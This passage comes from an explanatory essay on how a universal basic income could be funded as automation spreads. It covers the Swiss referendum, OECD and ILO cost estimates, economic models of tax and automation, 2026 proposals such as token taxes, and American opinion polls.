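The cost depends heavily on what one includes. The total payment would have been 35% of GDP. The Swiss government (2014) put the additional taxes at 153 billion francs, or 26% of GDP, by adding the 128 billion from earnings to the 25 billion gap. But most of the 128 billion would have gone back to the same workers who paid it. Under the campaigners' plan, the money still to find was 25 billion, about 4% of GDP. Opponents quoted the largest figure, but the smallest is also misleading because it ignores the plan's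 effect on the rewards of part-time work.

### What existing budgets would buy

A government could pay only a small basic income without raising taxes. The OECD (2017) estimated the size of such a payment in four countries using a microsimulation, a computer program that applies a country's tax and benefit rules to a sample of real households. The researchers replaced most working-age benefits and the tax-free income allowance with a basic income that cost the same.

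| Country | Monthly payment per adult | Poverty line for a single person | Poverty rate before | Poverty rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | €527 | €1,074 | 7% | 8% |
| France | €456 | €909 | 6% | 9% |
| Italy | €158 | €737 | 13% | 13% |
| United Kingdom | £230 | £702 | 10% | 15% |

In Britain, 2% of people in working-age households would escape poverty and 7% would fall into it, because the reform takes money from people on benefits and spreads it over everybody. The losers would include early retirees and many low-income households that already receive a benefit. The 58-year-old insurance clerk who has lost her occupation could be in either group. Italy does better because its existing support was so patchy that even €158 a month was nearly twice the minimum it paid to a single person.

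Herwig Immervoll, an economist at the OECD, concludes from the longer study that a basic income would close gaps in coverage but would need very large tax rises to reach a meaningful level. He also concludes that it would not be a cost-effective way to reduce income poverty. This is convincing for the economies he studied, where most adults have jobs and helping only the few who don't costs the state much less. Marienthal's guaranteed jobs, for example, cost only €242 a month more per person than ordinary benefits.

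A payment set at the poverty line costs far more than these budgets allow. Ortiz, Behrendt and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Basic Income proposals in light of ILO standards* (the ILO is the United Nations labour agency), estimate the cost for 130 countries, with children paid half the adult rate. Their estimates are 17.9% of GDP in the Middle East and North Africa, about 25% in Asia, Europe and Latin America, and 50.3% in sub-Saharan Africa. These are gross figures, like the 35% for Switzerland.

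Ortiz and colleagues think a few levies on financial activity could raise up to 23.2% of GDP in high-income countries, which would cover nearly the whole cost of a basic income. That seems very optimistic, since banks and traders would do less business or move it abroad. They argue more convincingly that a basic income should come on top of social insurance and extra support for disabled people, because a modest payment that replaced both would leave many people worse off. But then it can't draw on much of the existing welfare budget.

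### When there are fewer earnings to tax

The ten-adult town funds its floor with a tax on earnings, and the Swiss scheme would mostly do the same. Such a tax is a poor way to insure people against the loss of work. If only three of the ten adults still earn $40,000, the basic income requires all $120,000 of their pay and leaves them with $12,000 each, like everyone else. The top-up requires 70% of their pay and also leaves them with $12,000 each. If only two still earn $40,000, their total pay is $80,000, and a top-up for the other eight would cost $96,000, so no tax on earnings could pay for either scheme.

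Funding would become harder long before that. If a tenth of Swiss workers had lost their jobs, the contribution from earnings would have fallen by about 13 billion francs, widening the gap from 25 billion to 38 billion. More people would also have needed the payment to live on.

However, the town need not be any poorer. If machines do the work of the eight who lost their jobs, the town may produce as much as before or more, but the income now goes to the owners of the machines. The question is how to tax that income.

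Korinek and Juelfs suggest taxing land, because its owners cannot respond by making less of it, and pollution, because the tax would reduce it as well as raise money. They would also tax unexpected gains from the new technology, because people cannot change past decisions to avoid the tax. Of these taxes, a land tax would discourage work the least, though Sumner doubts that politicians would let it raise enough.

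### Why targeting loses its advantage

Korinek and Juelfs think means-tested benefits are better than a basic income for now, because they put scarce money where people need it most. That advantage shrinks as more people need help. In the ten-adult town, the top-up costs a tenth as much as the basic income when one person is out of work, half as much when five are, and four-fifths as much when eight are. The drawbacks of means tests do not shrink in the same way, because people still have to prove that they are poor, which many find humiliating.

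Means tests also become less accurate when income comes mainly from capital, because wages appear on a monthly payslip, while the gain on unsold shares may not be recorded anywhere for years.

They recommend introducing a modest basic income soon and linking it to the part of national income that does not come from work. Suppose national income is $100,000 per adult, $40,000 of which goes to owners of capital and land, and the government pays out 5% of that $40,000. Each adult gets $2,000 a year, slightly more than Alaska's dividend in 2019. If machines then double national income and labour's share falls from 60% to 20%, the non-labour part rises to $160,000 and the payment to $8,000. Nobody has to predict when automation will arrive or agree that it has. If it never does, the government will have spent a fairly small sum on a benefit that was not strictly necessary.

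### Who should stop working first

Automation also raises the question of who should stop working, if some people must. Korinek and Juelfs work out what a society would choose if it could allocate work and income freely and cared equally about everyone's well-being. They find that the people whose work adds least would stop first, and that everyone would get the same income whether they worked or not.

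Suppose everybody values a free day at $50. A cleaner whose day's work is worth $20, because a robot can do the same for $20, should stay at home, since her free day is worth more than the cleaning. A nurse whose day's work is worth $120 should go to work. As machines make society richer, people care less about an extra dollar and value their time more. Once a free day is worth more than $120, the nurse should stop working too.

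Most welfare systems make benefits for low earners conditional on work. Korinek and Juelfs think this wastes people's time if the work produces almost nothing, except for people who enjoy their jobs so much that they should carry on even if they add nothing to output. They accept that governments might encourage work for a while if it keeps people connected to one another, or if people underestimate how much it benefits them, but they expect societies to find better ways of providing these benefits eventually.

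This is an ideal, as they say, and it ignores incentives. A nurse who would get the same income at home has no financial reason to go to work. A real basic income lets people keep most of what they earn, but taxes have to fund it. If the nurse pays a third of her $120 daily earnings in tax, she keeps $80 and goes to work. At a 60% tax rate she keeps $48, which is less than her free day is worth to her, so she stays at home and the hospital loses work worth $120.

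Economists would call the nurse's decision to stop a distortion because the tax caused it. They would not say this of the cleaner, who stops because her work is worth less than her time. A basic income is therefore the least distorting remedy only if the taxes that fund it are low. The cash trials could not test this, since recipients paid no extra tax to fund them.

### Firms' reasons to automate

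In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model why firms might replace workers too fast. They find that a basic income would not stop this, though some people hope it would do that as well.

In their example, scaled here to a wage of $100 a day, a machine does a worker's task for $30, so replacing her saves $70. She recovers 30% of her lost pay from a new job or benefits, so her income falls by $70. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. Seven firms share those sales equally, so the firm that replaced her loses only $5.

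Each further task is harder to automate than the one before. If the extra cost rises by $1 with every percentage point of tasks that a firm automates, a firm that loses only $5 in sales stops at 65%. If the seven firms could act as one, they would count the full $35 in lost sales and stop at 35%. The extra automation leaves both owners and workers worse off, because the fall in sales outweighs the savings. A firm that held back alone would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs, and would forgo the savings.

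In the model, a basic income adds the same amount to a firm's sales whether or not the firm automates another task. It raises living standards and profits, but firms still automate 65% of tasks. A tax on profits makes no difference either, because the choice that gives a firm the highest profit before tax also maximizes the 70% it keeps. Retraining, which gets people back into paid work, and giving workers a share of profits both narrow the gap. Only a tax on each automated task closes it. In this example the right tax is $30, the part of the lost sales that falls on the other six firms.

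Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn against applying this conclusion to every kind of basic income. They find that payments made only to displaced workers, such as wage insurance, narrow the gap because they replace some of the lost spending. The contrast with a basic income seems to depend partly on leaving out the tax that funds it. In the ten-adult town, a worker who loses a $40,000 job has $26,667 less to spend under either scheme, because she also stops paying tax. Whether total spending held up would depend on who made up the missing tax.

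The model also assumes that owners spend much less on the industry's products than workers do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that relaxing this assumption does not remove the problem. But Korinek and Juelfs point out that an economy can run on investment rather than consumer spending, which is a reason to doubt that the whole economy would fall into the trap. The firmest conclusion is that a basic income meets the need for money, but slowing automation would take another policy.

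### Which tax would last

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (September 2026), Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka compare ways of sharing the gains if AI learns to do every economically valuable task better than people. They argue that a basic income's effect on inequality depends mostly on the tax that pays for it.

In their framework, production needs both thinking and physical equipment, such as computers and robots. As long as people must do some of the thinking, human thinking is scarce, and the people who do it receive a large share of income. Once AI can do all of it, software is abundant and equipment is scarce, so nearly all income goes to the owners of equipment. A tax on the use of AI software, such as a "token tax" on the units of text that AI models process, would then bring in a shrinking share of national income. Taxes on capital, including computers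 and robots, would keep their value.

They also point out that a fixed payment soon shrinks relative to average income in a fast-growing economy. If it starts at 15% of average income and incomes double, it falls to 7.5%. They favour either a basic income that rises with income from capital or universal basic capital, which gives every citizen an equal stake in the capital itself.

A tax on capital income and a public stake in capital can fund identical payments. If capital earns $50,000 per adult, a 20% tax and a 20% stake would each yield $10,000 per adult. Growiec and colleagues suspect, though they call this speculative, that the tax would give owners stronger reasons to hide income, move capital abroad and lobby for the payment to lag behind profits. Citizens with a stake would share in any rise in profits without a new law. They would have to be barred from selling it, or those short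 of money would sell and the old inequality would return.

Their framework deliberately leaves out how markets work and what people want, so it can show the direction of each policy's effect but not its size. It also assumes that the profits from AI software fade. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) assumes nearly the opposite. It simulates a population of households in an economy that pays about an eighth of its output to the owners of AI models. Wossnig considers this share cautious and thinks it could rise to a quarter or more.

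In his simulations the best tax depends on where those owners live. If they live in the country, as in the United States, the government can tax their wealth. If they live abroad, as most do in Britain's case, the money leaves as licence fees. Suppose a British firm replaces a receptionist who costs it £30,000 a year with an AI service from California that costs £10,000. About a third of the cost of employing someone in a rich country is tax, so the government loses about £10,000. The firm's profit rises by £20,000, and a 25% tax on that increase recovers £5,000, while the £10,000 fee goes to California.

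Wossnig finds that taxes on profits, robots and tokens mostly miss these fees, but that taxing AI sales where the customer is, or licence fees as they leave the country, would reach them. He also finds that if a country promises a universal income without enough tax to cover it, its debt grows out of control. Growiec and colleagues disagree with him about how long the profits from AI software will last, but neither model supports relying on a token tax.

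Several Americans nevertheless proposed such taxes in 2026. Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search engine DuckDuckGo, suggested a 10% surcharge on what people pay for tokens, with the money reserved for displaced workers. Mark Cuban, an investor, suggested a fixed charge per token. A serious flaw of a fixed charge is that it would soon exceed the price of tokens, which has been falling by a factor of about 200 a year. A charge of one cent on a dollar's worth of tokens is a 1% tax, but at that rate the same tokens would cost half a cent a year later, and the tax would be twice the price.

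### What AI leaders and politicians proposed in 2026

Dario Amodei would introduce support in stages, with long-term income support last. Knight quotes him as saying that taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a basic income. Amodei has also suggested a 3% levy on revenue from AI models. His taxes would fall on the people who gain from automation, which avoids the main weakness of the Swiss plan.

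It is hard to know when to move from one stage to the next. Anthropic's framework uses the unemployment rate, which doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work. Korinek and Juelfs's payment would rise with non-labour income, so nobody would have to notice that a threshold had passed.

Sam Altman's preference for ownership over fixed payments is close to the position of Growiec and colleagues. He told The Atlantic in May 2026 that he favoured public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", a share for everyone in the computing power that runs AI. In 2021 he had already proposed that large companies hand shares to a public fund that would pay every citizen a yearly dividend. Citizens who owned computing power would still need buyers for it, but Restrepo's model gives reason to expect it to keep its value longer than labour.

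Elon Musk expects work to become optional within 10 to 20 years and people to receive a "universal high income", so that nobody will need to save. This is unaffordable for now. Paying each of roughly 270 million American adults $60,000 a year would cost about $16 trillion, around half of what the country produces annually. It could become affordable if machines multiplied output several times over and the state could tax their owners, but a person who stopped saving today would be relying on both.

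German politicians have been less specific. Neither Friedrich Merz nor his digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, names an amount or a tax in the remarks that Mureithi reports. Kirsten Herrmann of Mein Grundeinkommen, the charity behind the German trial, wants a basic income in place before a labour market crisis, the opposite order to Amodei's. Starting early would give people security during the transition, but it would also mean paying for a basic income while targeted benefits are still sufficient and cost much less.

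### What voters say

Pollsters seldom ask people to compare a basic income with other remedies, but the Pew Research Center came close in *Automation in Everyday Life* (2017). It asked Americans to imagine that machines could do most human jobs. In that case, 60% favoured a guaranteed income covering everyone's basic needs, and 58% favoured a national programme paying people to do tasks even if machines could do them faster or more cheaply. People could support both, so the poll does not show which they preferred. A larger majority, 85%, wanted to limit machines mainly to dangerous or unhealthy work.

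Support is lower when the question is about the present. In a 2018 survey by Gallup and Northeastern University, 48% of Americans backed a basic income for workers who lose their jobs to AI. In 2020, Pew asked about $1,000 a month for every adult citizen, without mentioning machines, and 45% were in favour and 54% against. These polls came before ChatGPT, and opinions may have changed since.

Unlike a poll, the Swiss vote could change the constitution, and it followed months of argument about the 208 billion francs. According to ElectionGuide, 76.9% voted no.
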